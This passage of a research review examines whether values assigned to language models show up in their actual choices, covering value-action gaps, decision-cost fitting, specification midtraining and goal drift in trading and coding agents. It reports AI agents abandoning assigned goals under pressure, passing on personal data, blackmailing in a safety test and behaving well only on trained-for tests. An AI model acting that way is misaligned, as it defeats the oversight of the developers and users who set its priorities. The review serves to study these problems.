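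They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before it. Nie and colleagues' training on ratings had similarly altered verdicts.

### One cause or two?

These experiments suggest that a model's answers and choices can share a cause, and that training on either can change that cause. But training can also change one without the other. Ratings of conformity fell without the expected change in verdicts, and several Qwen3 models learned choices that they could not report. Whether the cause is shared seems to depend on the model, the behaviour and how far the training has gone.

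Qwen3 8B appears in both sets of experiments. Training on ratings changed its verdicts more than it changed the other two models' verdicts, yet after training on choices its reports were worse than guesswork. Training on answers may therefore change choices more easily than training on choices changes answers, at least in a small model. But the tasks were very different. Nie and colleagues worked with broad values that the model already knew from ordinary text, while Atkinson and colleagues taught it random numbers about invented people.

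The shopper experiment would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could train a model to report that Macbeth cares a lot about ceiling height, without showing it any of his choices, and then see which condos it picks for him. Running the experiment in both directions on the same model with the same weights would show whether training on reports affects choices as much as training on choices affects reports.

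## Is the value missing, or the knowledge of how to apply it?

When Nie and colleagues lowered their models' ratings of conformity, the models' verdicts on disputes did not shift as expected. Perhaps the training changed only the ratings, or perhaps it weakened the value but the models didn't identify the disputes as being about conformity. A wrong choice after steering can have several causes, and a developer has to know which one to fix.

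### Four possible causes

Suppose a developer steers an assistant to value security. A user has $6,000 in savings and a job contract that ends next month. The user asks whether to lend a friend $5,000, and the assistant recommends the loan.

| Possible cause | What went wrong | What might change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The model never adopted the value | It gives financial safety no more weight than before | Stronger or different steering |
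| It misread the facts | It assumed that the contract would be renewed | Telling it that the job is ending |
| It did not see that the value applied | It treated the question as one about friendship | Pointing out that the loan puts the user's savings at risk |
| It weighed the value wrongly | It saw the risk but put helping the friend first | Telling it which value has priority |

The last column is only a rough guide. Pointing out the risk to the user's savings also prompts the model to give security more weight, so a change in the advice wouldn't prove that the model had overlooked the risk. The last cause assumes that the developer set a priority. If the steering was only meant to give security more weight, a model could do that and still reasonably recommend the loan.

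### Recognising a value and adopting it

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ability to recognise a value with their ability to act on it. The researchers built a test, VALACT-15K, from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten actions for every post, one for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each.

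Ten models answered the questions and filled in a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Huang and colleagues also recruited 55 people and kept the 47 who passed the attention checks. How highly the models rated the ten values correlated at .32 with how often they chose the matching actions. For the people, the correlation was .41.

Both links look weak, but we can't conclude much from these figures. They compare average profiles, so each correlation is calculated from only ten points, one for each value. With so few points, a correlation has to reach about .63 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The difference between models and people is therefore not meaningful either.

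Some options may also be better advice than others. In one post, a separated parent is upset that their ex-partner is taking their three-year-old to meet his new girlfriend without discussing it first. One option is to propose a meeting about their agreement on new partners. Another is to remind the ex-partner of the family traditions they both agreed to uphold. Someone who cares deeply about tradition might still propose the meeting, because it is more likely to help.

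If many questions are like this, the choices partly reflect which values tend to produce good advice. That would help explain why the choices of every pair of models correlated at .99 or higher, and why the average model's choices correlated at .99 with the average person's. Huang and colleagues instead conclude that training has given models from American and Chinese companies nearly the same values, which would also explain the results.

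The researchers then assigned values to four of the models in two ways. In one condition, they named a value and told the model to pick the option that fitted it best. The models picked the intended option 88.7% of the time on average. Two experts with doctoral-level training scored 91.3% on a similar task with 50 questions, so the models recognised the values almost as well as the experts did.

In the other condition, the model had to answer as a person who strongly held the value. Accuracy fell, most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 on achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and argue that models find it harder to act on a value than to recognise it.

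The drop is statistically clear but small, and some of it may not be a failure. A person who strongly values achievement also cares about other things and might sensibly choose a different option for a family problem, but the scoring counts that as an error. The researchers also report drops of up to 10% on questions where the model had first recognised the value correctly. But selecting only those questions sets the starting accuracy at 100%, so it can only stay the same or fall. Rewording and repeating the recognition task would show how much of the drop is ordinary inconsistency.

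These models could usually recognise a value and choose as someone who held it would. But the prompt named the value, and the models had four options to choose from. The assistant in the loan example would have to notice for itself that security was at stake, and then write the advice without a set of options.

### Values that drop out of the reply

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested free-form advice with a framework called VALDI. VALDI has 4,941 requests for guidance, none of which explicitly mentions a value. For each request, a model says whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. In a separate task, it writes a reply to the user.

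These ratings match the reply more closely than a general questionnaire would, because both concern the same situation. A model that rates security as worth encouraging here has already connected the value to the case. If its reply then leaves security out, the cause must be something other than a failure to make that connection.

The models wrote some replies directly and others after writing out four steps of reasoning. Two other models then detected the values in each reply and judged whether the reply encouraged or discouraged them. The table shows how well the ratings agreed with the replies on a sample of 500 requests. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and random labels score about .30.

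| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .453 | .415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .477 | .498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .477 | .432 |
| Qwen3 8B | .442 | .399 |

In three of the four models, replies matched the model's stated values less well when it reasoned first. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", because the reasoning looks principled but doesn't bring the reply closer to those values. The drop was small, though. Across all the requests, GPT-4o's direct replies differed from its ratings by a total of about 3.4 steps over the ten values, where one step is the distance from "encourage" to "neutral". When it reasoned first, the total was about 3.6.

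The scores also make the mismatch look larger than it is. A reply that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral on it, and short advice can't promote six or seven values at once. The averaging method can also lower the scores, because it gives "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage" equal weight however often each occurs. Suppose a model's aim is to encourage benevolence in 95 cases out of 100, and its replies do so in 95. If the five exceptions among the aims and the five among the replies fall in different cases, aims and replies agree 90% of the time but score only .32, close to chance. This could explain why GPT-4o scored near chance on benevolence and self-direction, which it often aimed to encourage.

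Rakshit and colleagues also tracked which values in GPT-4o's reasoning were missing from its reply. Power, achievement and stimulation were often missing, while security and universalism were more likely to remain. The researchers suggest that training has taught the model to keep its replies socially acceptable. But people often reason about a consideration to decide whether it matters. A model that considers whether a user should seek more status, then leaves the subject out of its reply, has failed to act on a value only if it also stated that this user's case called for encouraging that value.

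### Correcting the reasoning or the reply

The researchers then built an automatic editor to close the gap. It compares the values in a text with the model's own ratings, lists what is missing, exaggerated or contradictory, and has a model rewrite the text. One version edits only the reply. Another edits the reasoning, and the model writes a new reply from it. A combined version edits the reasoning first, then edits the new reply if it still doesn't match the ratings. The table gives GPT-4o's results with up to two rounds of rewriting.

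| Text corrected | Agreement before | Agreement after | People preferring the revised reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | .451 | .577 | 65% |
| Reasoning | .432 | .444 | 60% |
| Reasoning, then reply if needed | .432 | .521 | 71% |

By the automatic score, correcting the reasoning did almost nothing, while correcting the reply worked fairly well. But the same value detector both guided the rewriting and scored the result, so keeping the rewrites it rated highly would almost certainly raise the score.

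The human judgments are a better check. For each of 60 requests, annotators saw the target values and two anonymous replies, and chose the reply that better matched the values. They preferred all three kinds of revision to the originals, but the advantage of editing the reply was much smaller than in the automatic scores. With only 60 requests and the ties left out, 65% and 60% are too close to rank. The comparisons also had different starting points, since the reply editor revised direct replies while the other two revised replies written after reasoning.

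The experiment shows that GPT-4o could write replies closer to its stated values once it had a list of what to change. So the model was able to express the values that were missing from its first replies. However, in the loan example, the editor could add a sentence about financial safety without changing the recommendation to lend the $5,000. The detector identifies values in the text, but a user may care more about the recommendation.

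### How a belief can change a choice

Everyday advice rarely has a single correct answer, so it is hard to tell a factual mistake from a difference in values. This is easier in medical diagnosis, because researchers can ask how likely an illness is and, separately, how bad each kind of error would be.

Suppose a model can call a patient ill, call them well, or defer the decision. Let *p* be the model's believed probability that the patient is ill. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness, and 0.5 for deferring, whether or not the patient is ill.

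| Decision | Expected cost | With these costs |
|---|---|---|
| Say "ill" | (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm | 1 − *p* |
| Say "well" | *p* × cost of a miss | 4*p* |
| Defer | cost of deferring | 0.5 |

A model that minimises expected cost outputs "ill" when 1 − *p* is below 0.5, or *p* is above 0.5. It outputs "well" when 4*p* is below 0.5, or *p* is below 0.125. Between those points, it defers. Two models with the same costs can therefore make different choices about the same patient. A model that estimates the risk at 45% defers, while one that estimates it at 55% outputs "ill".

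Suppose a developer has told a model to use these costs, and it labels a patient "well" when the true risk is 30%. It should have deferred. It may have wrongly estimated the risk at below 12.5%, or it may have estimated the risk correctly but treated a miss as less serious than the developer intended. At a risk of 30%, "well" has the lowest expected cost only if a miss costs less than about 1.67 (0.5 / 0.3). We can't tell from the decision alone which explanation is correct.

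A model can make both errors and still decide correctly. Under the developer's costs, the right choice for a patient with a 20% risk is to defer. A model that sets the cost of a miss at only 2 should say "well" to anyone whose risk it estimates at below 25%. But if it also overestimates this patient's risk as 30%, it still defers.

### Working out the costs from decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for separating the two. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition in one prompt, and for its decision in another. They then calculate which weights on each kind of error would best explain the model's decisions, given those probabilities.

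A model won't always choose the option with the lowest expected cost, so the calculation treats cheaper options as more likely rather than certain. If *L* is the expected cost of an option, then

*P*(option) = e^(−*L*) / (sum of e^(−*L*) over all three options)

In the example above, the expected costs for a patient with a 30% risk are 0.7 for "ill", 1.2 for "well" and 0.5 for deferring. The formula gives the three choices probabilities of 35%, 21% and 43%. The researchers repeat this for every patient and search for the three costs that make the model's actual decisions most probable.

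If every cost were ten times larger, deferring would still be the most likely choice, but its probability would rise to 88%. The absolute size of the costs therefore reflects how consistently a model chooses. Only the ratios between them show its priorities, such as how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss.

Yamin and colleagues applied the method to heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek R1. They also asked each model directly what costs it would use, for the task in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, gave the decision the model made.

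| Model | Reported costs, in general | Reported costs, for a patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three options at random, which would be right about 33% of the time. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse it was to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm, compared with the ratio their decisions implied.

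The fitted costs have an unfair advantage because the researchers derived them from the same decisions they were explaining. Fitting the costs to half of the patients and predicting decisions about the rest would be a fairer test. Fitted costs can also score well simply because a model makes the same choice almost every time. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's reported costs matched none of its diabetes decisions, while the fitted costs matched 98.6%. Yamin and colleagues found that some models almost always deferred under the basic prompt. A deferral cost close to zero would easily predict such decisions without revealing how the model weighs one error against another.

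The gap between reported and fitted costs also varies by model. Llama's reported costs matched its decisions slightly better than the fitted costs did on infant crying (66% against 60%) and fever (64% against 60%). The results are good evidence that self-reported costs can be badly wrong, but not that they are always useless.

### Telling a model which costs to use

A prompt that states the costs is a very specific form of steering. To test it, Yamin and colleagues gave the models several sets of costs and fitted new costs to the resulting decisions. They measured how far each ratio moved toward the one in the prompt:

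progress = 1 − log(steered / target) / log(baseline / target)

Suppose a model starts by treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, a ratio of 1, and the prompt calls for a ratio of 4. If its later decisions imply a ratio of 2, its progress is .5, because it has made one of the two doublings needed. The researchers counted progress from .8 to 1.2 as on target, which in this example is a ratio between about 3.0 and 5.3.

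The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort was the most likely to hit the target, and GPT-5 with minimal effort was the most likely to fall short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot. For GPT-5, 12.5% of the ratios moved away from the target with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort. DeepSeek's ratios moved away even more often. Moves away from the target were also more common for the cost of a miss than for the cost of deferring.

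Yamin and colleagues tested whether the prompts failed because the models misestimated the patients' risks or because they didn't use the new costs. They first simulated each model keeping its original beliefs and applying the prompted costs perfectly. The predicted improvement correlated only .56 with the actual improvement. When they used the costs fitted to the steered decisions instead, the correlation rose to .91.

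This suggests that most of the shortfall came from using the wrong costs. Some of the improvement in the correlation is built in, though, because the second prediction draws on the decisions it is meant to explain. The method also can't show why a model acted as if it had different costs. A model that accepts that a miss costs 4, but makes an arithmetic mistake when it compares the options, could make the same decisions as a model that had settled on a cost of 2. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that they can describe only a model's observable behaviour, not what produces it.

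### When facts and values affect each other

To test whether a model had misread the facts, Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of illness to its decision prompt. If that corrected only the model's beliefs, its decisions should have improved by the amount its original costs implied. But the predicted and actual improvements had a weak negative correlation (−.26). When the researchers also allowed the costs to change, the correlation was .75.

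Giving the models a probability made them defer less, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. So if a model decides better after someone supplies the facts, a lack of facts may still not have caused its original mistake, because the added information may also have changed how it weighs the errors.

The values in the prompt also influenced the beliefs that some models reported. When Yamin and colleagues included costs in the question about probability, the models' answers changed, although the cost of missing an illness has no bearing on how likely the patient is to be ill. Llama's probabilities typically differed by .10 when the researchers repeated the same question and by .22 when they added costs. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were .09 and .11.

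The fitted costs changed little when the researchers added random errors to the reported probabilities or averaged five answers, so ordinary noise is unlikely to explain the results. These checks don't rule out that a model consistently reports one probability and acts on another.

### Training on reasons

If a model has learned a value but doesn't apply it in new cases, more examples of correct choices may not help, because the same choices can fit several rules. A model trained to advise against large loans to friends could learn to protect people's savings, to distrust their friends or to discourage spending. All three fit the training examples but lead to different advice when a user asks about paying for a medical check-up.

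Anthropic has proposed a method called model spec midtraining to address this. A model specification is a written account of how a model should behave. After initial training on general text, the model trains on varied artificial documents that discuss what the specification requires and why. It then trains on examples of the desired behaviour. The documents are meant to make it clearer which rule the examples illustrate.

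Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives some evidence that explanations help with unfamiliar decisions. Training on prompts very similar to a safety test greatly reduced blackmail in that test, but did not improve results on an assessment the training hadn't targeted. Documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended values, did improve behaviour, although they looked nothing like the tests. So did fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and the most effective training also taught the model to explain why.

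A more technical post from Anthropic warns that training too close to a test can leave the developer worse off, because the test stops detecting bad behaviour that largely continues elsewhere. Survey fine-tuning carries a similar risk when a developer uses the same questionnaire to train the model and to check the result.

These are a company's findings about its own models, and they concern serious misconduct more than an assigned priority such as security over friendship. They also don't establish whether the documents strengthened a value or showed the model where it applies, because a document that explains why honesty matters can do both. To separate these effects, researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that argue for a value and another on documents that only explain how to recognise it in practice, then test both on the same new decisions.

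Training on reasons also changes how a model explains itself, which can make the result harder to judge. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares models trained on three versions of the same rules favouring American options and certain cheeses. One version gave no motivation, one presented the rules as assigned to the model, and one presented them as a way to benefit America. After each choice, the researchers asked the model to explain it. The model trained on assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model trained on rules meant to benefit America cited benefits such as American jobs. The model given no motivation mostly gave other reasons, such as how well a cheese melts.

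The explanations followed the training, but they are still statements about a choice and may not give the real reason for it. A model could favour a cheese because it was on the list and mention American jobs because they appeared in the training documents. A better test would separate the rule from its purpose, for example by offering a choice between an American brand made abroad and a foreign brand made in Ohio. A model that had learned to care about American jobs should prefer the foreign brand.

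## Do assigned values last through long tasks with tools?

Most of the experiments so far end after one reply or one choice, but many products now run a language model as an agent, which works toward a goal over many steps. The agent calls tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reads each result before deciding what to do next. Developers call the program that connects the model to its tools a harness.

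A developer usually states the assigned value once, in the system prompt. Thirty steps later, the conversation may contain tens of thousands of words about the task and nothing more about the value. The agent also sets itself smaller goals, and one of them can start to guide its choices instead. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching a topic after they have found what they needed. Earlier sections offer little evidence about such tasks, because Slama and colleagues' null result on tasks with tools concerned preferences that nobody had assigned, and the MACHIAVELLI games offered a fixed list of moves.

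### Two ways to reach the same result

Suppose a company tells two agents to put customers' privacy first. In a questionnaire, both rate privacy 6 out of 6. Each agent then prepares 20 customer records for an outside analyst. For each one, it can remove the names or send the record unchanged, which is quicker. After record 10, a colleague starts sending complaints about delays.

| Record | Agent A | Agent B |
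|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the names | Removes the names |
| 10 | Sends the names | Removes the names |
| 11, after one complaint | Sends the names | Removes the names |
| 15, after three complaints | Sends the names | Sends the names |
| 20 | Sends the names | Sends the names |

Steering never transferred to Agent A's choices, while Agent B acted on the value at first and then drifted away from it. The two agents look the same in the last record, and someone who inspected only the first would approve Agent B. Agent A needs different steering, but a reminder halfway through the task might be enough for Agent B.

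### Assigned values without pressure

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 4,335 tasks in simulated software environments. Two values conflict in each task, but the instructions don't mention the conflict. A language model scores how far the agent's steps express each value. When the researchers gave four unsteered models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks with tools, the models' priorities differed markedly between the two formats.

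They also told three models to follow an order of five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) that was far from each model's usual order. With the order in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up at exactly the intended rank, compared with 1 for a random order. But this measure counts only exact matches, so GPT-5.4 got no credit for moving care from last place to second when the target was first.

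The average rose to 3.7 when Dong and colleagues supplied the order as a skill, a set of instructions built into the harness. But they tested the prompt in a basic harness and the skill in three others, using the best of the three for each model, so some of the improvement may come from the harness. With another set of values, changing only the harness moved conformity from seventh to second among Claude Sonnet 4.6's priorities.

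### Working habits that resist instructions

Agents also differ in how they go about a task. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 408 records of models doing everyday tasks and identified 23 such differences, which they call axes. These include whether the agent asks the user questions before it answers, afterwards, both or never, and how it handles requirements that can't all be met. The researchers then had 18 models do 86 new tasks three times each, with web search, a tool for running code and a simulated user. A language model labelled the behaviour in each run and agreed with the majority of human annotators in 84% of the cases checked.

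Song and colleagues tested steering by prompting two Gemma 4 models, with 31 and 12 billion parameters, to adopt the behaviour they showed least often on each axis. The table gives the share of runs with the requested behaviour.

| Requested behaviour | 31B, before and after | 12B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Use many decorative symbols | 16.5% → 98.4% | 3.2% → 96.5% |
| Search the web only after a first full answer | 4.3% → 37.2% | 4.7% → 28.3% |
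| Handle missing information in the least usual way | 1.6% → 11.6% | 1.6% → 1.6% |
| Cite sources throughout | 4.1% → 6.6% | 3.2% → 8.5% |
| Average of all 23 axes | 3.6% → 23.0% | 3.3% → 21.5% |

These are habits rather than values, and the prompts named the desired behaviour, so the experiment resembles a set of positive controls. Even so, the models didn't show the requested behaviour in more than three quarters of the runs. Some of the shortfall may come from the tasks. For example, an agent that has already given a full answer may have no reason to search the web.

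Across the 22 axes where both models had the same target, the changes in one model correlated at .91 with the changes in the other. Some habits therefore seem harder to change than others, much as Campbell argued that some acts are harder than others for people. But both models belong to the same family, so the order of difficulty may not hold for models from other families.

Training was no more successful. Song and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model on records of Claude Opus 5 doing the tasks, then compared the two models' habits on 17 other tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical habits, their similarity was .604 before training, .601 after Gemma learned to imitate Opus, and .607 after preference training that favoured Opus's runs over Gemma's. Neither change was statistically significant. The trained models still closely resembled the original Gemma (.908 and .932). Training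 on records of its work was not enough to pass on Opus's habits to Gemma, but the researchers had the resources to train only this one model.

Steering can also affect decisions it shouldn't. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness in agents' long-term memory, then gave the agents professional tasks in which those traits should not matter. An agent might choose too small a backup for a company's files because its memory contains a note that the user likes bargains. The eight models chose worse tool settings at rates of .38 to .83, compared with .05 to .12 when the memories were neutral.

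### Thirty quarters of trading

Researchers study drift by giving an agent a goal and then exposing it to messages that favour a competing one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, act as portfolio managers in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent traded shares for 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year, while emails and news articles argued for the other goal. None of the messages directly ordered it to change goals.

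The drift score compares each run with one that had no such messages:

drift = share invested according to the goal without pressure − share with pressure

If an agent puts 80% of its available budget into low-emission companies when it is not under pressure and 60% when it is, its drift is 0.2. The score is the difference between these two shares, so an agent that ignored its goal from the start would show no drift. The score therefore measures Agent B's problem but not Agent A's.

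Agents told to maximise profits drifted more than agents told to minimise emissions. When the goal was stated plainly, their drift scores were between .51 and .93, compared with .25 to .37 for the emissions goal. Arike and colleagues can't tell whether the models preferred lower emissions or whether the messages favouring lower emissions were more persuasive. Telling agents that the goal was their "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift in both directions.

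That instruction worked less well in another experiment, in which the agent pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64. Agents failed to sell their old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

Conversation length alone doesn't seem to cause drift. Replacing the profit phase with one equally long message of repeated text removed most of the drift. When the researchers replaced the agent's own earlier turns with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such turns. This suggests that agents partly copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

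### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a stricter prompt. Over 30 steps under pressure, these models hardly drifted. They then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, although they had resisted the same pressure when they started from the beginning. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

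In another of their experiments, which is closer to ordinary steering, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with extended reasoning usually switched. A developer who changes an agent's assigned value halfway through a task can't assume that the new prompt will outweigh the agent's record of its own earlier choices.

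Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions rather than from a model abandoning its goal. For example, GPT-5 mini fell short of its goal until the prompt stated that its budget included the shares it already held.

### Coding against the instructions

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more realistic work. The agents completed 12 programming requests in random order, under a system prompt that favoured one value over another. For example, one prompt required the agent to pass on users' personal data without anonymising it, to keep the data more useful. The agent then saw code comments in favour of privacy, including some reporting that auditors had objected. The researchers also reversed the values and ran each version without the comments. They ran every condition ten times and searched the finished code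 to check whether the agent had followed the prompt.

The table shows how the direction of the assigned priority affected results in the trading and coding experiments. It also includes a hospital simulation in which Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones.

| Assigned priority | Pressure toward | Length | Departure from the priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit (four older models, plain prompt) | Lower emissions | 30 steps | Drift of .51 to .93 |
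| Lower emissions (the same models) | Profit | 30 steps | Drift of .25 to .37 |
| Profit (newer models, strict prompt) | Lower emissions | 30 steps | Almost none |
| Insured patients (newer models) | The sickest patients | 45 steps | Low for most models |
| Efficient code (GPT-5 mini) | Security | 12 requests | All runs by the ninth request |
| Security (GPT-5 mini) | Efficient code | 12 requests | Little |
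| Useful data (GPT-5 mini) | Privacy | 12 requests | Nearly all |
| Privacy (GPT-5 mini) | Useful data | 12 requests | Almost none |

GPT-5 mini broke the efficiency rule in none of its ten runs at first and later in all ten, so the rule had affected its choices before it drifted. When the code had no comments arguing for privacy, the model always followed its instructions to favour useful data, so the comments must have caused the change. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, away from privacy, when comments argued for more useful data. Saebo and colleagues suggest that training has given each model priorities that the comments can appeal to.

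Some of these departures may be good judgment. An engineer who reads that auditors have objected to a data transfer should probably stop and ask. Stopping to ask can't score well on this test, which looks only for one of two patterns in the code and excludes any request the agent refuses. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) makes the related criticism that recent drift studies rely on hostile pressure and a forced choice between two goals.

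An agent can also depart from its plan as part of doing its assigned task. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where agents build browser games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan 100% of the time early in large projects and 91.4% in the last quarter. It kept working on the assigned game throughout, and most of the unplanned work was on features approved after it had written the plan. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still have no general criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation.

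The drift experiments are also shorter than some real tasks. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed coding sessions of up to 9,643 steps and found that many models gradually lost their usual assistant manner. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the session history with a summary did not reliably restore that manner. The paper studied how models presented themselves, not whether they kept an assigned value, but it suggests that 30 or 45 steps may be too few to detect slow changes.

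### The missing questionnaire

None of these experiments gave a steered agent a values questionnaire and then followed the same agent through a long task. Arike and colleagues came closest, by asking agents to state their goal at the end of a run. Models that drifted more also named the wrong goal more often. But each agent answered in the same conversation, where it could still see its trades, so it may have worked out its goal from what it had just done. The researchers also had no answers from the start of the run for comparison.

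Song and colleagues used a questionnaire only with unsteered models, asking 14 of them how they usually behave on each of the 23 axes. The answers matched the models' most common behaviour on 51% of the axes, compared with 33% for random answers. This is a weak result, given that the questions were about the same habits the researchers had observed. Broad personality questions predicted behaviour even less well in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which compared 80 unsteered models' self-ratings with their working styles. The correlations averaged only .11 in absolute value.

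A direct test would give a steered and an unsteered copy of a model the same questionnaire, then run both through the same task, with and without pressure. Comparing the difference in their first choices with the difference in their ratings would show how much of the steering's effect on ratings carried over to choices. If the two copies' choices became more alike later in the task, that would show drift.

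Researchers could also repeat the questionnaire during the run. *SPASM* (2026), a study of simulated conversations, describes a way to do this without disturbing the task. Before each turn, a separate call gives the model the same system prompt and history and asks it a fixed set of questions. The answers never enter the main conversation. Researchers could compare them with answers to the same questions in a fresh session that has the system prompt but no history. The questionnaire could warn a developer of drift if the ratings with the history fell before the choices changed, but not if they stayed high while the agent began sending out customers' names.

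## How should a decision-based test of an assigned value be built?

A developer can combine methods from the earlier experiments into one test of an assigned value. In the example below, a company wants its purchasing assistant to put the environment before cost. The example is invented, but Walmart already uses language-model agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

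### A purchase at four prices

In each run, the assistant has to order something for the company, such as 2,000 cardboard boxes. Two suppliers can deliver the right boxes on time. The ordinary supplier charges $10,000, and its boxes cause four tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The green supplier's boxes cause two tonnes and cost $10,000, $10,500, $11,000 or $12,000, which is a green premium of 0, 5, 10 or 20%. If the test used only one price, a model that would pay any premium could make the same choice as one that would refuse the next price up.

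The assistant looks up the quotes with one tool and places the order with another, and a simulated purchasing system charges the company's account. The researchers score the order itself, so an assistant that praises the green supplier and then orders from the other one gets no credit. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied shopping agents in a similar way in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock shop page of eight products and a tool for adding one to the cart. Wang and colleagues argue that a choice reveals a preference only if the model has to carry it out. A simulated order spends no real money, but it does test whether the assistant acts on the value when it uses its tools.

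The assistant can also refer the purchase to a manager. Real purchasing systems have escalation procedures and human sign-off, so a forced choice would hide how often the assistant would refer a purchase, which the company needs to know. Discarding the referrals would distort the comparison, as discarding neutral answers did for Mahajan and colleagues. The researchers report referrals separately and calculate every percentage from all purchases, including referrals.

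Each purchase has its own conversation so that the assistant cannot copy its earlier orders. The questionnaire also runs in separate conversations, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that a questionnaire earlier in a conversation can change what a model does next.

### Predicting the choice beforehand

Before anyone runs the model, several raters read each purchase and predict which supplier a buyer would choose if they put the environment first, and which if they put cost first. The raters must not see the model's choices, because almost any choice can be explained afterwards as an expression of the value. For example, a sympathetic researcher could say that paying $2,000 to avoid two tonnes of emissions shows commitment to the environment, but could also say that refusing saves the money for a better environmental project.

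If the raters disagree about a purchase, neither choice is clear evidence of whether the model follows the value, and the researchers should rewrite the purchase or leave it out. Disagreement is most likely at the 20% premium, because "environment before cost" literally sets no upper limit, but many people would assume one. The company would then have to say more precisely what it wants, preferably before the test.

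### Four versions of the assistant

The researchers run the same purchases with four system prompts. One assigns the value, and another assigns its opposite, putting cost before the environment. A third contains an unrelated sentence of similar length. The fourth directly instructs the model to buy from the lower-emission supplier whenever the premium is 20% or less.

The test needs a prompt that assigns no value, because many models already favor environmental protection. In *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026), 31 models answered 17 questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes. Nineteen scored above the average German adult on both parts of the survey, which cover feelings and beliefs about the environment. If such a model buys the green product after steering, it might have done so without steering.

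Testing the opposite value as well helps check whether the prompt's wording affects choices by itself. Any prompt that mentions the environment may draw the assistant's attention to the emissions figures. If green purchases rise under both "environment before cost" and "cost before environment", mentioning the environment probably caused the rise. The opposite value also leaves more room for choices to change when the unsteered model already buys green most of the time.

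The direct order is the positive control, because a model that can't find the lowest-emission supplier when ordered to can't make a meaningful trade-off between emissions and price. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar check in its tests of how models trade one economic goal against another, such as efficiency against equality among workers. Alongside the trade-off, it reports how consistently the model chooses and how well it does when it has only one goal to pursue.

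A prompt such as "put the environment before cost" is close to an instruction, so this version of the test partly measures obedience. The test would be more demanding if the developer trained the value into the model. It would then use four copies of the model instead of four prompts. As in Nie and colleagues' experiment, the copy with no assigned value should go through the same training with unaltered answers.

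### Ruling out simpler explanations

An assistant may also choose the "wrong" supplier because it misread the quotes or didn't see which one fitted the value. To check for this, the researchers show it the quotes in another conversation and ask which supplier is cheaper, which has lower emissions and which one a buyer would choose if they put the environment first.

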